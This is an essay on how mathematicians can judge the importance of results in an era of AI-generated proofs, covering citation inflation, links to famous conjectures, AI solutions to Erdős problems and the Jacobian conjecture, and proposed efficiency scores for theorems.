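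In practice, mathematicians would read papers that a company had advertised, that settled a problem they had heard of, or that other people had already cited, rather than picking at random. The last habit can give equally good papers very different citation counts. Suppose two papers have one citation each, and every later author cites one of them with a probability proportional to its current count. If the first author chooses paper A, the next will choose A with probability 2/3. In the long run, every split of the citations is equally likely, so half the time one paper ends up with at least three times as many as the other. Smolinsky and colleagues suggest that models of this kind may fit mathematics especially well.

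This kind of luck affects human papers too, but a specialist who reads both a much-cited paper and a neglected one can notice that the neglected one is just as good. When there are far more papers than readers, there may be no specialist who has read both.

### When machines write the citing papers

AI systems write reference lists along with theorems. If each of the 264,000 AI papers had 24 references, AI would produce 6.3 million citations a year, compared with about 3 million from people. Citation counts would mostly reflect what AI systems cite.

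Some of those citations would be good evidence. If a system uses somebody's lemma in a proof and cites it, the lemma was useful for that proof. But a human citation is informative partly because the author spent months on the paper and thought the subject worth the time. An AI system can produce a paper with much less effort. It could work through Yates's endless list of squares, publish each case separately, and cite the same introductory paper every time, which would soon give that paper more citations than anything Stein wrote.

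Citations from one model are also less informative than the same number from different people. Pooling many judgements helps because different judges make different mistakes. If the errors of any two equally reliable judges have correlation c, then the average of k judgements is as accurate as that of

k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

independent ones. With c = 0.01, a thousand judgements are worth about 91 independent ones. With c = 0.5 they are worth only two. These values of c are illustrative, but a thousand copies of one model, with the same training and the same search tool, probably share many of their mistakes. If the search tool tends to return papers that already have many citations, the copies will also reinforce whatever lead those papers had.

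Citation counts would be easy to inflate deliberately. One popular score for researchers is the h-index, the largest number h such that the researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. If 101 texts under one name all cite each other, each has 100 citations and the name has an h-index of 100. *Sneaked references* recounts how Cyril Labbé raised an h-index in 2010 with meaningless texts that carried a fixed set of references. Anyone who opened those texts could have seen the trick, but current AI systems can write papers with real theorems and proofs that Lean accepts, and give a plausible reason for every citation. Filters for self-citation would not help much, because they compare authors' names, and two people who use the same model to write their papers have different names.

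A database could probably keep out most mass-produced references by counting only citations from trusted sources. *Mathematical Reviews* already takes citations only from selected journals, and Docampo's algorithm gives more weight to better sources. But someone has to decide which sources to trust, and for a journal that decision depends largely on how well its referees judge papers. The count would therefore still rely on experts, even though it was attractive because they lacked the time to judge the work.

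## Is a link to a famous conjecture a sign of importance?

Anyone can lengthen a list of references, but a conjecture becomes famous only after many able people have spent decades trying and failing to settle it. Someone who judges a new result by its link to a famous conjecture relies on their judgement that the question matters, and doesn't need to understand the new work. A hiring committee that knows no number theory can still find out that a candidate has settled a well-known question posed by Erdős.

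A link to a famous conjecture is evidence that many mathematicians wanted the answer and that the methods they knew weren't enough to find it, so whoever found it probably had a method they lacked.

Failed attempts alone don't make a question important. In a remark quoted in a Hacker News discussion, Gauss said he had little interest in Fermat's Last Theorem as an isolated statement, because he could easily write down many others that nobody could prove or refute. The theorem became important because of its connections to other mathematics. Kummer proved it for many exponents using a theory of factorisation that became a foundation of modern number theory.

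### A solved conjecture as a certificate

Bessis calls the solution of a big conjecture a "cryptographic proof" of conceptual innovation. In cryptography, a puzzle can be so laborious that a correct answer shows that somebody did the work. Bessis thinks new concepts and understanding matter most, but nobody can measure them. Since people rarely solved a big conjecture without a new concept, a committee could reward the proof and usually be rewarding a concept too.

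Some made-up figures show how this inference works. Suppose mathematicians make 10,000 serious attempts on hard conjectures, and 1,000 of these involve a new idea. If 20% of the attempts with a new idea succeed, and 0.1% of the others do, there will be 200 solutions with a new idea and 9 without, so a solution is a very good sign of a new idea. Now suppose a machine makes the same attempts, and 10% of those without a new idea succeed. There will then be 900 solutions without a new idea, and only 18% of all solutions will contain one.

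Bessis gives reasons to expect something like the second case. A machine may find a correct proof so long and shapeless that nobody can extract a concept from it. In April 2026 he imagined an AI company producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year, though he didn't expect exactly that. The real proof came seven months later and was much longer.

His other reason is what he calls the Overhang, the results that follow from connecting work already in the literature. For example, the definition he invented for his best-known proof turned out to be essentially equivalent to a construction from a distant branch of algebra. He suspects that a good language model could have noticed the resemblance and solved the conjecture before him. He estimates that a professional mathematician has read a few hundred articles out of millions, while a model can train on all of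 them.

The Overhang also suggests the best reply to Bessis, which is that connecting distant subjects is often itself the new idea. Bessis himself cites René Descartes's link between algebra and geometry as an example of how much such a connection can achieve. The AI result on Erdős's unit distance problem used ideas from a distant field, and within days mathematicians had applied related techniques to other important problems, as Quanta Magazine reports. Machines may also learn to build theories. Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medallist who has joined OpenAI, points out in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* that people also said AI would never do research mathematics.

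Bessis is right that a committee can no longer infer that a proof contains a new concept just because it solves a famous conjecture, though he probably goes too far if he means that AI solutions contain no new concepts. Somebody now has to look for the concept in the proof, a step that committees could once skip.

### Did mathematicians only ever reward the first proof?

Marcus Zibrowius, a mathematician in Düsseldorf, thinks this account flatters the profession. In *Disgusted by AI?* (2026), he argues that mathematicians have always valued the first proof of a theorem above a nicer proof or a beautiful explanation. Colleagues may compliment an explanation, but a first proof can get someone a job. Mathematicians rarely apply for grants to find a more digestible proof of a known theorem, and they worry more about being beaten to a result than about whether colleagues can follow their work.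 He describes an eminent mathematician who worked through the summer holidays to publish a construction that an AI model had suggested, because anyone else who asked the model would get the same one. On this view, the AI companies are following standards the profession already had.

His evidence shows what mathematicians reward, but people can reward something because it usually comes with something else they want. This fits Tao's point that progress on one goal of mathematics was usually progress on the others. Mathematicians also rewarded a first proof only if people already cared about the statement. Every item on Yates's endless list of squares could be a first proof, but none would get anyone a job. Much of the judgement had therefore gone into choosing the statement. Robert Langlands even won the Abel Prize in 2018 largely for a programme of conjectures he had not proved.

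Zibrowius is still right that the profession did little to reward understanding separately. It had few habits or institutions for recognising a new concept that came without a new theorem, and it needs them now.

Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI Crisis*, observes that the people who completed the last step of a major problem came to judge the importance of everything else. If so, expert opinion and links to famous conjectures are not independent proxies for importance. When a panel of celebrated problem-solvers considers a solved problem important, the two proxies agree partly because the panelists were chosen for solving such problems.

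### What a bare answer teaches

Counterexamples have always weakened the case for treating a link to a famous conjecture as a sign of importance. Leonhard Euler conjectured that a fifth power is never the sum of fewer than five other fifth powers of positive whole numbers. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin ran a computer search and found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. This settled a question almost two centuries old, but nobody needed a new concept to find the counterexample or to check it.

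The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, concerns maps built from polynomials, such as the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). The Jacobian determinant of a map, which we compute from its derivatives, measures how much the map stretches areas or volumes near each point. The example map has determinant 1 everywhere, and its inverse is also a polynomial map, which sends (x, y) to (x − y², y). The conjecture was that every polynomial map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere has a polynomial inverse.

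On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample in three variables. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from his very casual post. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it with a proof checker called Isabelle. They note that Alpöge credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, with work that led to the map. The map sends (x, y, z) to (u, v, w), where

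u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere. But it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it can't have an inverse. A patient student can check this with school algebra and some calculus. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning.

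The formula settles the question for three or more variables, since we can add variables that the map leaves unchanged, but not for two. We also can't tell from the formula how anyone could have found it. Three polynomials of this degree in three variables have 360 coefficients in total. Even if each could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷² combinations, so something must have guided the search.

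A careful reader can work out part of an explanation. If we change the signs of x and y, u stays the same while v and w change sign. When v and w are both 0, the map therefore sends a point and its mirror image to the same place, which is what happens to the second and third points. This doesn't explain why the determinant is constant, which is the surprising part. Other people soon supplied more, and Lenz, a fact-checking site, lists an infinite family of counterexamples by Gallagher from 20 July and a geometric explanation by Speyer from 23 July.

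Earlier work also made the answer more informative. Stuart Wang proved in 1980 that the conjecture holds for polynomials of degree two. Hyman Bass, Edwin Connell and David Wright then showed how to turn any counterexample into one of degree three with more variables. Applied to the new map, which has degree seven, their method shows that the conjecture already fails at degree three. The bare answer would have taught mathematicians much less if they had not spent decades building theory around the question.

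### Equivalences that cost nothing

A theory can't settle a conjecture the way a single theorem can, so people often value a theory because one of its statements implies or is equivalent to a famous open problem. Such links can be very easy to make.

Take the question of whether P differs from NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve reasonably fast, and NP is the class for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. Now define a set G that contains 0, and that also contains 1 if P = NP. Add its elements as remainders on division by 2. G is always a group, and we have a theorem:

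G has only one element if and only if P differs from NP.

The proof is one line. If P differs from NP, then G contains only 0, and otherwise it contains 0 and 1. The statement that G is trivial is therefore equivalent to P ≠ NP, one of the most famous problems in computer science, but proving this equivalence adds nothing to our knowledge of groups or computers.

Anyone would notice this trick, but it is easy to disguise. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Start with the group of all powers of a symbol a, and for every even number above 2 that breaks the conjecture, add the rule a = 1. The group is infinite if the conjecture is true and has one element if it is false. Mathematicians routinely define groups by rules of this kind, so this version looks more respectable, but it is just as empty. We could do the same for any conjecture that a computer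 can test one number at a time.

Implications are even easier to produce. For any statement T, the combined statement "T is true and P differs from NP" implies that P differs from NP. A machine could link its theory to a thousand open problems this way in an afternoon, and Lean would accept every proof.

### What makes a link real

Unlike these tricks, the link that led to the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem gave number theorists new ways to work on the problem. In the 1980s Gerhard Frey noticed that a solution aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ would produce a very strange curve, y² = x(x − aⁿ)(x + bⁿ). Ken Ribet proved that this curve would violate a conjecture connecting such curves with modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions. Number theorists could then use what they knew about modular forms on Fermat's problem. Partial progress was useful too. Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, proved the conjecture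 for only one large family of curves, but this was enough because the family included Frey's curve.

Neither kind of progress is possible with the group G. Group theorists know a great deal about groups with one or two elements, but none of it helps with the P versus NP problem. And no one can obtain a weaker theorem about computers by proving that G is partly trivial.

Even a real link to a famous conjecture can be common. For thousands of practical problems, including a version of finding the shortest route through many cities, a fast method exists if and only if P = NP. These equivalences are useful because a program that is good at one problem can often help with another. But researchers have proved so many of them that a new one seldom makes a problem important.

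A program could catch many of the empty links without an expert. If we replace "P = NP" with some other statement throughout the definition of G, the proof still works, so it never used any fact about P or NP. The disguised version of Goldbach's conjecture has the same flaw, since we can replace the test for sums of two primes with any other test on whole numbers. Ribet's proof, by contrast, would fail if we replaced Fermat's equation with an arbitrary one. With proofs in Lean, software could make these substitutions and check whether the proof still compiles. Somebody could pass this test by adding unnecessary steps that use real facts about P and NP, so the software would also have to remove such steps, which is harder.

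Transferred methods and partial results are harder to check for, because they may take years to appear. Bessis recounts how John McKay noticed that 196,883 + 1 = 196,884. The first number came from the Monster, an enormous group of symmetries, and the last from modular forms. The idea that the two subjects were related seemed so ludicrous that mathematicians called it Moonshine. Richard Borcherds later proved that they were related, and received a Fields Medal in 1998. A program that looked for transferred methods early on would have found none and rated the link a coincidence.

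A program can therefore reject some empty links, but it can't safely reject every link that hasn't produced anything yet. Even after the program finds a partial result, someone has to decide whether the result was worth having.

### When the sign expires

A link to an open problem is informative only while the problem is open. Let S be a famous conjecture and T a statement from a new theory. Once somebody settles S, simple logic determines what remains of the link:

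| Link | If S turns out to be true | If S turns out to be false |
|---|---|---|
| T implies S | True of every statement T | T is false |
| S implies T | T is true | True of every statement T |
| T is equivalent to S | T is true | T is false |

In two of the six cases the link becomes uninformative, because every statement has it. In the other four we learn whether T is true, which can be valuable but happens only once. For example, Jacques Dixmier's conjecture about algebras of differential operators was known to imply the Jacobian conjecture for the same number of variables, so Alpöge's map also refuted Dixmier's conjecture in three variables. After that, showing that a new theory implied either conjecture would only prove that the theory contained a false statement.

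Once a famous conjecture is proved, work linked to it stays important only for its methods. Number theorists still use Ribet's theorem on other equations, long after Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem. If a theory's reputation depended only on its link to the conjecture, people need another reason to study it.

Mathematicians used to have decades to find a link between a theory and a famous conjecture. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* expresses regret at the loss of a beautiful conjecture and predicts that machines will solve other highly ranked problems. If they do, a ranking of theories by their links to open problems could change within months, even if nobody learned anything new about the theories.

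### The supply of good problems

New conjectures could replace the ones that AI settles, but Tao (2026) doubts that they will arrive fast enough. In a thread of 8 September on Mathstodon, a social network for mathematicians, he warned that people were mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". He compared mathematics to a country that is surrounded by ocean but short of drinking water. There are infinitely many possible problems, such as finding a distant digit of π, but most show no sign of leading to insights or connections, or are too easy or too hard for anyone to learn from trying.

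Later in the thread, Tao explained why AI makes good problems harder to find. A promising problem is usually just beyond what known methods can do. AI has made many problems in some areas similarly easy, so mathematicians can no longer locate that boundary by seeing what is difficult for people. They can't easily locate a new boundary for AI either, because the systems keep changing and companies don't disclose what their systems failed to solve. A full list of the problems that OpenAI's model failed to solve before the October release, including the effort spent on each, would help mathematicians decide which problems might still require a new idea.

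Some participants in the Hacker News discussion replied that AI could also propose new problems. Perhaps it could, but a new problem has no history of failed attempts. Another participant pointed out that nobody can quickly replace a problem that serious people have worked on for ten years without success. AI systems could make a great many attempts in a week, and their failures would be decent evidence that a problem is hard, but not that anybody wanted the answer.

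Failed attempts by machines also would not necessarily leave behind the useful ideas that human attempts often did. The Indian Express reports that Tao, in a lecture at Caltech in October, called open problems "lighthouses" that guide exploration. He argued that failed attempts and partial progress can teach mathematicians more than the final solution, and that solving a problem too quickly can keep them from exploring other approaches.

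Mathematicians may also stop telling each other about their best problems. Tao says that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it before the original project has reached its potential. This gives researchers a reason to keep promising directions secret, after centuries of sharing them openly. If they do keep them secret, fewer new problems will become well known, and work linked to a well-known conjecture will increasingly be linked to one of a shrinking number of old ones.

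## What do AI solutions to Erdős problems and named conjectures show?

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems in papers and letters. Some are central questions in number theory and combinatorics (the study of counting and arranging things), and others are curiosities that almost everyone forgot. Since 2025, people have tried AI systems on hundreds of these problems, and mathematicians have examined many of the solutions closely, so we can check how often solving a known problem produced something that mattered.

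### Erdős's prizes and Bloom's list

Erdős often offered money for a solution. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that he might offer a token $10 or $25, or thousands of dollars if he considered the problem important or difficult. According to Quanta Magazine (2017), his first large payment was $1,000 to Szemerédi in 1974. He also offered $5,000 for a stronger statement than Szemerédi's theorem. As listed on the website Erdős Problems, the statement is that if the reciprocals of a set of whole numbers add up to infinity, the set contains evenly spaced runs of every finite length. The reciprocals of the primes add up to infinity, although the primes make up a vanishing share of the whole numbers.

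The prizes Erdős offered are a crude measure of importance, because a large one may mean that he thought the answer mattered, or only that he thought it would be hard to find.

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, started the website in 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which problems people had solved. Where Erdős had been unclear, Bloom worked out the most sensible version of the question. He hoped that modern methods would clear away the obscure problems and leave a core of interesting, difficult ones. Willems reports in *Erdős problems in the AI era* that the site's database held 1,221 problems on 17 October 2026, of which 576 were resolved.

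Bloom warns on the site that a problem's "open" status reflects only his current belief. In practice, it roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. Nobody may have tried hard to solve the problem, but the case for treating a solved conjecture as a sign of importance depends on earlier attempts having failed.

### Problems that only looked open

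In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to Erdős problems. He later deleted the post, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts. The model had found ten "open" problems whose solutions were already in the literature. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* traces this work to Mehtaab Sawhney, a Columbia mathematician who was browsing Bloom's site. The work was useful, but mathematicians probably hadn't needed these solutions much, since they had lost track of them so easily.

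Two hobbyists, Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who had left college before finishing, then tried to get new solutions from GPT-5.2. They found that it made little progress when they described a problem as unsolved, so they presented the problems as easier than they were. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a solution to problem 333, which concerns sums of sets of whole numbers. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. An AI counterexample to problem 397 also had a precedent, because the problem turned out to be a variant of one from the 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team.

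GPT-5.2 Pro solved Problem 728, which asks when certain numbers are divisible by others, by 4 January 2026. Another AI tool checked the logic, and nobody could find an earlier solution. Liu (2026) nevertheless calls the problem minor in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, and Barreto stresses that the proof closely follows earlier human arguments. Tao, who keeps a public wiki of AI results on the Erdős problems, likewise observed that the solutions AI systems found on their own were mostly short and used standard techniques, and that people often discovered a very similar result in the literature afterwards.

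Problem 1196, about sets in which no number divides another, was the first clear exception among the hobbyists' results. Physics World reports that mathematicians had worked on it for 60 years and that the model's unusual approach led to a proof less than a page long. Castelvecchi contrasts the proof's glimpses of original thought with the reworked techniques in some of Price's earlier solutions. Tao and Lichtman wrote up the proof with Price and Barreto. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to check such proofs himself.

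### Correct answers to the wrong question

We can't tell from Price and Barreto's successes how often such attempts fail. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives the full figures for a larger attempt. In December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research system built on Google's Gemini model, on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open.

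| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Open problems attempted | 700 |
| Solutions that Aletheia's own checker accepted | 212 |
| Solutions that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Correct proofs of some version of the problem | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Answers that seemed to be new | 5 |
| Answers worth a research paper on their own | 0 |

Three of the five new answers settled only part of a problem. The other eight answers already existed. Aletheia found five of them in the literature and worked out the other three itself. One was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors apparently didn't know they were answering Erdős. The team spent more time looking for old solutions than checking proofs, and their count of new answers fell from nine to five as they searched. They warned it might fall further, and Quanta Magazine later gave it as four.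 The team thinks it quite likely that people had also found the remaining answers but never published them because they didn't seem important enough.

Most of the 50 correct proofs that missed the question came from misunderstood words. One term Aletheia confused was completeness. A set of whole numbers is complete if every large enough whole number is a sum of distinct members of the set, and strongly complete if this stays true after we remove any finite number of members. It is easy to show that a complete set can be so sparse that each member is at least twice the one before. The powers of 2 are an example, since every whole number is a sum of distinct powers of 2.

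The answer is no for strong completeness. The (n + 1)th member of such a set is at least 2ⁿ. If we remove one of the first n members, the remaining n − 1 smaller members have at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ different sums, so they miss at least half of the numbers below the (n + 1)th member. This happens for every n, so the remaining set misses infinitely many numbers. Both proofs are correct, but when a system proves the easy version, we learn nothing about the other version.

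Some mistakes are in Erdős's own statements of his problems, and a proof checker can't detect them. Aletheia found a nontrivial solution to problem 75 as Erdős had printed it, but outside experts then established that he had intended a different version.

In May 2026, the developers of a later DeepMind agent, which worked entirely in Lean, announced that it had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) reported in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine were formal statements covering only seven problems, because some were parts or variants of the same problem. The agent had clearly settled four of the seven. The answer to a fifth, problem 741, depended on the definition of "density", the share of whole numbers that a set contains. The agent disproved the claim for one definition and proved it for another. A third version is still open,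 though Bloom's site now marks the problem as solved. Of the last two problems, the agent settled two of the three parts of one and only a variant of the other.

### The unit distance problem

Problem 90, the unit distance problem, is far better known. The problem is to find the largest possible number of pairs exactly 1 apart among n points in the plane. A large square grid with spacing 1 has nearly 2n such pairs, because most points have four neighbours and each pair involves two points. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does very much better than this. More precisely, he conjectured that for any ε > 0, the number of pairs is always less than n¹⁺ᵋ once n is large enough.

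On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed δ > 0, there are arrangements with more than n¹⁺ᵟ pairs for arbitrarily large n. The model built these arrangements with tools from algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the fractions. Nobody had successfully applied those tools to this problem before.

Nine mathematicians checked the argument and wrote a simplified version. Gowers said that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's best journals, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". Tsimerman called the argument really impressive and the construction intimidating. OpenAI released these opinions with the proof, so a sceptic might want evidence from another source.

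That evidence came quickly, because other mathematicians found uses for the method. Four of them, including Bloom, applied related techniques to Erdős's sum-product conjecture. It says that for any set of n numbers, either the number of different sums of two members or the number of different products of two members must be nearly as large as n². For example, the numbers from 1 to n have only 2n − 1 sums but many more products, while the first n powers of 2 have only 2n − 1 products but n(n + 1)/2 sums. The four mathematicians constructed sets of real numbers for which both counts are smaller than the conjecture allows. The conjecture is still open for whole numbers.

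The unit distance result did what a solved conjecture is supposed to do, because it answered a question that specialists had worked on for decades and its method helped with another. Liu adds that Anthropic reported a slightly weaker disproof within days, which its own model had found independently, so the success was probably not a fluke of one system.

### Problems chosen in advance

Looking only at the famous successes gives too favourable a picture, while looking only at the 700 problems gives too poor a one. Adamczewski and Bloom tried to avoid both by choosing interesting problems before AI had solved them. Bloom picked 65 of the 652 problems that were open in August 2026. The resulting benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems, has 68 formal conjectures because one problem has two parts and another has three possible answers, stated separately.

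Bloom chose problems for which a human's solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. He calls the choice personal and subjective. Many of the problems he chose have no Erdős prize, and he left out some that have large ones.

Each of five AI models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its answer in Lean. GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. At that rate, a solution costs about $10,000. Adamczewski and Bloom gave Astra further attempts, often with a larger budget, and it solved three more. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem.

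Within weeks, that had changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release. Bloom had estimated that before this benchmark, AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of the same standard.

Astra's five solutions also show how much results can differ after such careful selection. Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of n whole numbers, none larger than N, in which every subset has a different sum. The powers of 2 up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ form such a set, but some sets have a slightly smaller largest member. For example, the subsets of {3, 5, 6, 7} have 16 different sums, and its largest member is 7, while the first four powers of 2 go up to 8. Erdős thought N could never be smaller than some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that N can be smaller than any chosen fraction of 2ⁿ if n is large enough.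 While trying to understand the proof, Bloom restated it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and found this version more natural.

The proof of problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture from 1962, is surprisingly short. A graph is a set of points with edges joining some of them, and a tree is a connected graph with no closed loops. The conjecture says that if n is at least k, a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k points. The proof considers every order of the graph's points and counts the edges at the first point in each. Over all n! orders, these counts add up to 2m(n − 1)!, where m is the number of edges in the graph. The main step is an inductive argument showing that if the graph is missing some tree with k points, the total is at most (k − 2)n!, so m is at most (k − 2)n/2.

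A mathematician can learn this argument in an afternoon and try it on other questions. Problem 571 also concerns graphs, but Bloom considers its proof the hardest of the five and expects that people will need some time to work out how it relates to earlier research. This difference between the proofs can't be seen from the name or the Lean certificate.

### The attempts that nobody announces

The benchmark was partly a response to Tao's complaint that companies announce successes but not failures. In his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, he also said that companies often don't disclose how much computing they used or how much human experts guided the system, and that it is often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.

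OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August, describes the results as a selection and says the tokens needed to find them cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent money on without finding a solution. The announcement could look the same whether a system had solved ten problems out of 20 or out of 4,000.

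An AI's failures on other problems affect what we can infer from a solved problem's reputation for difficulty, though they don't make the theorem less important. Suppose a company tries a thousand problems that all seem equally hard. Some of them will have a simple solution that everyone overlooked, and a machine will tend to solve those. So the solved problems will, on average, have been easier than people thought, and mathematicians' long history of failure on a problem is weaker evidence that its solution contains a new idea than it would be if the company had chosen that one problem in advance.

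In October, OpenAI disclosed in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. This answers much of the worry that humans guided the work, though Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results.

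Leech and colleagues also report that OpenAI claimed a full solution for 63% of the 372 results, or about 234, and a special case for another 27%. The full solutions are about 6% of the roughly 4,000 problems attempted. This isn't quite a success rate, because OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. We can't tell how many of the remaining problems the model failed to solve and how many it solved in a way that seemed too minor to publish.

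Specialists have begun to trace where the ideas in these solutions came from. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer reports that OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems both use an unusual trick that he had used in his own work, which replaces a geometric space with an object from a different subject. He called the solutions deeply creative. This looks like a case of Bessis's Overhang, with the machine connecting published work that nobody had connected. Other geometers can also conclude from Sauer's account that the trick is probably worth learning, which they couldn't tell from the names of the two problems.

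### When the authors do the counting

People outside AI companies also announce solved problems. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, collected all 32,944 mathematics papers that appeared on the main preprint server between 1 March and 20 August 2026, and used a language model to search each one for statements about the use of AI. In 1,712 papers, the authors said that AI had contributed to the mathematics itself, for instance by helping to construct a proof. The share of such papers rose from 1.39% in March to 14.09% in August.

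These papers contain 717 records of named open problems. The authors describe 510 as fully resolved, 93 as partly resolved and 103 as still open, and the other 11 are unclear. Jin and colleagues say they didn't check any of the mathematics, so these figures reflect only the authors' claims.

Their list of the oldest resolved problems shows that a problem's name can mislead. The top entry is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which Srinivasa Ramanujan conjectured in 1913 and Trygve Nagell proved in 1948. The paper listed for it used a tool for writing formal proofs, so it probably gave a computer-checked proof of a known theorem. Another entry lists the sum-product conjecture as disproved without specifying the version for real numbers, although Bloom included the whole-number version among his open problems in August.

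Many of the named problems also have a short history. The year the problem was posed could be found for only 329 of the survey's 717 records. Of these, 92 were from before 2000 and 36 were from 2026. A problem from 2026 can be very good, but few people can have tried and failed to solve it in the months before the authors reported on it.

### What a reader can conclude

In early 2026, news that AI had solved an open Erdős problem was almost no evidence that the result mattered. Even after the DeepMind team had removed all the wrong proofs and misreadings, most of the remaining answers were not new and none deserved a paper. By late October, the same news about one of Bloom's 65 problems was good evidence that specialists had wanted the answer. AI systems had improved greatly in between, but it matters more to the reader that Bloom had judged those problems interesting before anyone knew which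 of them AI would solve.

The exact statement proved or disproved matters nearly as much as the choice of problem. Liu asks people not to claim major progress on a famous conjecture after solving a weak variant of it. Even an honestly announced result can leave open the case experts care about. Liu says that experts mostly care about the Jacobian conjecture in two dimensions, which Alpöge's counterexample doesn't settle.

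A search for earlier solutions and a full list of failed attempts can rule out some unimpressive explanations for a success, but neither can show that the proof contains anything useful. The best evidence of usefulness so far is that other people have used the method on a different problem, as they did after the unit distance result.

One of OpenAI's October results does well on most of these counts. The Riemann hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function that controls how the primes are spread out all have real part 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none of these zeros has real part above 7/8. Nobody had proved any bound below 1 before, and one mathematician told Proofs and Prompts that he had thought of the result as science fiction. The formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, so there is little room for a misreading.

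About six weeks later, the proof of the full hypothesis replaced 7/8 with 1/2, which made the October theorem a special case, so the theorem can remain important only for its method. Leech and colleagues report that the paper's stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible, and that four other papers in the same release cite it. Those citations are weak evidence, because the same model wrote all five papers.

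## Can importance be read from a statement and its proof?

A theorem that answers no known question has no prize, no place on Bloom's list and no history of failed attempts. Anyone who judges it on the day the proof appears has only the statement, the proof and the earlier results that the proof uses. Several researchers have proposed ways to calculate importance, or something close to it, from these alone. A program could then score thousands of theorems without anyone reading them.

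### Short statements with long proofs

One idea is that a theorem is valuable if it is easy to quote but hard to establish. Anyone who quotes Fermat's Last Theorem in one line avoids having to repeat Wiles's proof. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, turn this idea into a formula. The complexity of a proof is the total length of all the statements in it. A theorem P can have many proofs, so let m(P) be the complexity of the simplest one, and let l(P) be the length of the statement of P. The efficiency of P is

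E(P) = m(P) / l(P)

If a statement has 50 symbols and the statements in its simplest proof add up to 100,000 symbols, its efficiency is 2,000. Barkeshli and colleagues picture mathematics as a willow tree, with longer statements higher up. A proof climbs through long intermediate statements, and an important theorem is a leaf that hangs back down near the ground.

No program can calculate m(P) for every statement, because it would first have to determine which statements have proofs. Once we have a proof of P, a program could in principle check whether any shorter text is also a proof. But there are too many texts to check in practice, since an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 symbols. Barkeshli and colleagues also consider replacing both lengths with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given text, but no program can compute that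 in general either.

In practice, people have to calculate the score from the proof they have, so it depends on how well that proof is written. Suppose a machine finds a rambling proof of 100,000 lines and a mathematician later cuts it to 1,000. The theorem's score falls by 99%, even though people now understand the theorem better.

### An enormous prime

Even with the simplest proof, a statement can have a huge ratio and little importance. For example, the statement that 2¹³⁶²⁷⁹⁸⁴¹ − 1 is prime takes only about 20 characters, but the number has 41,024,320 digits.

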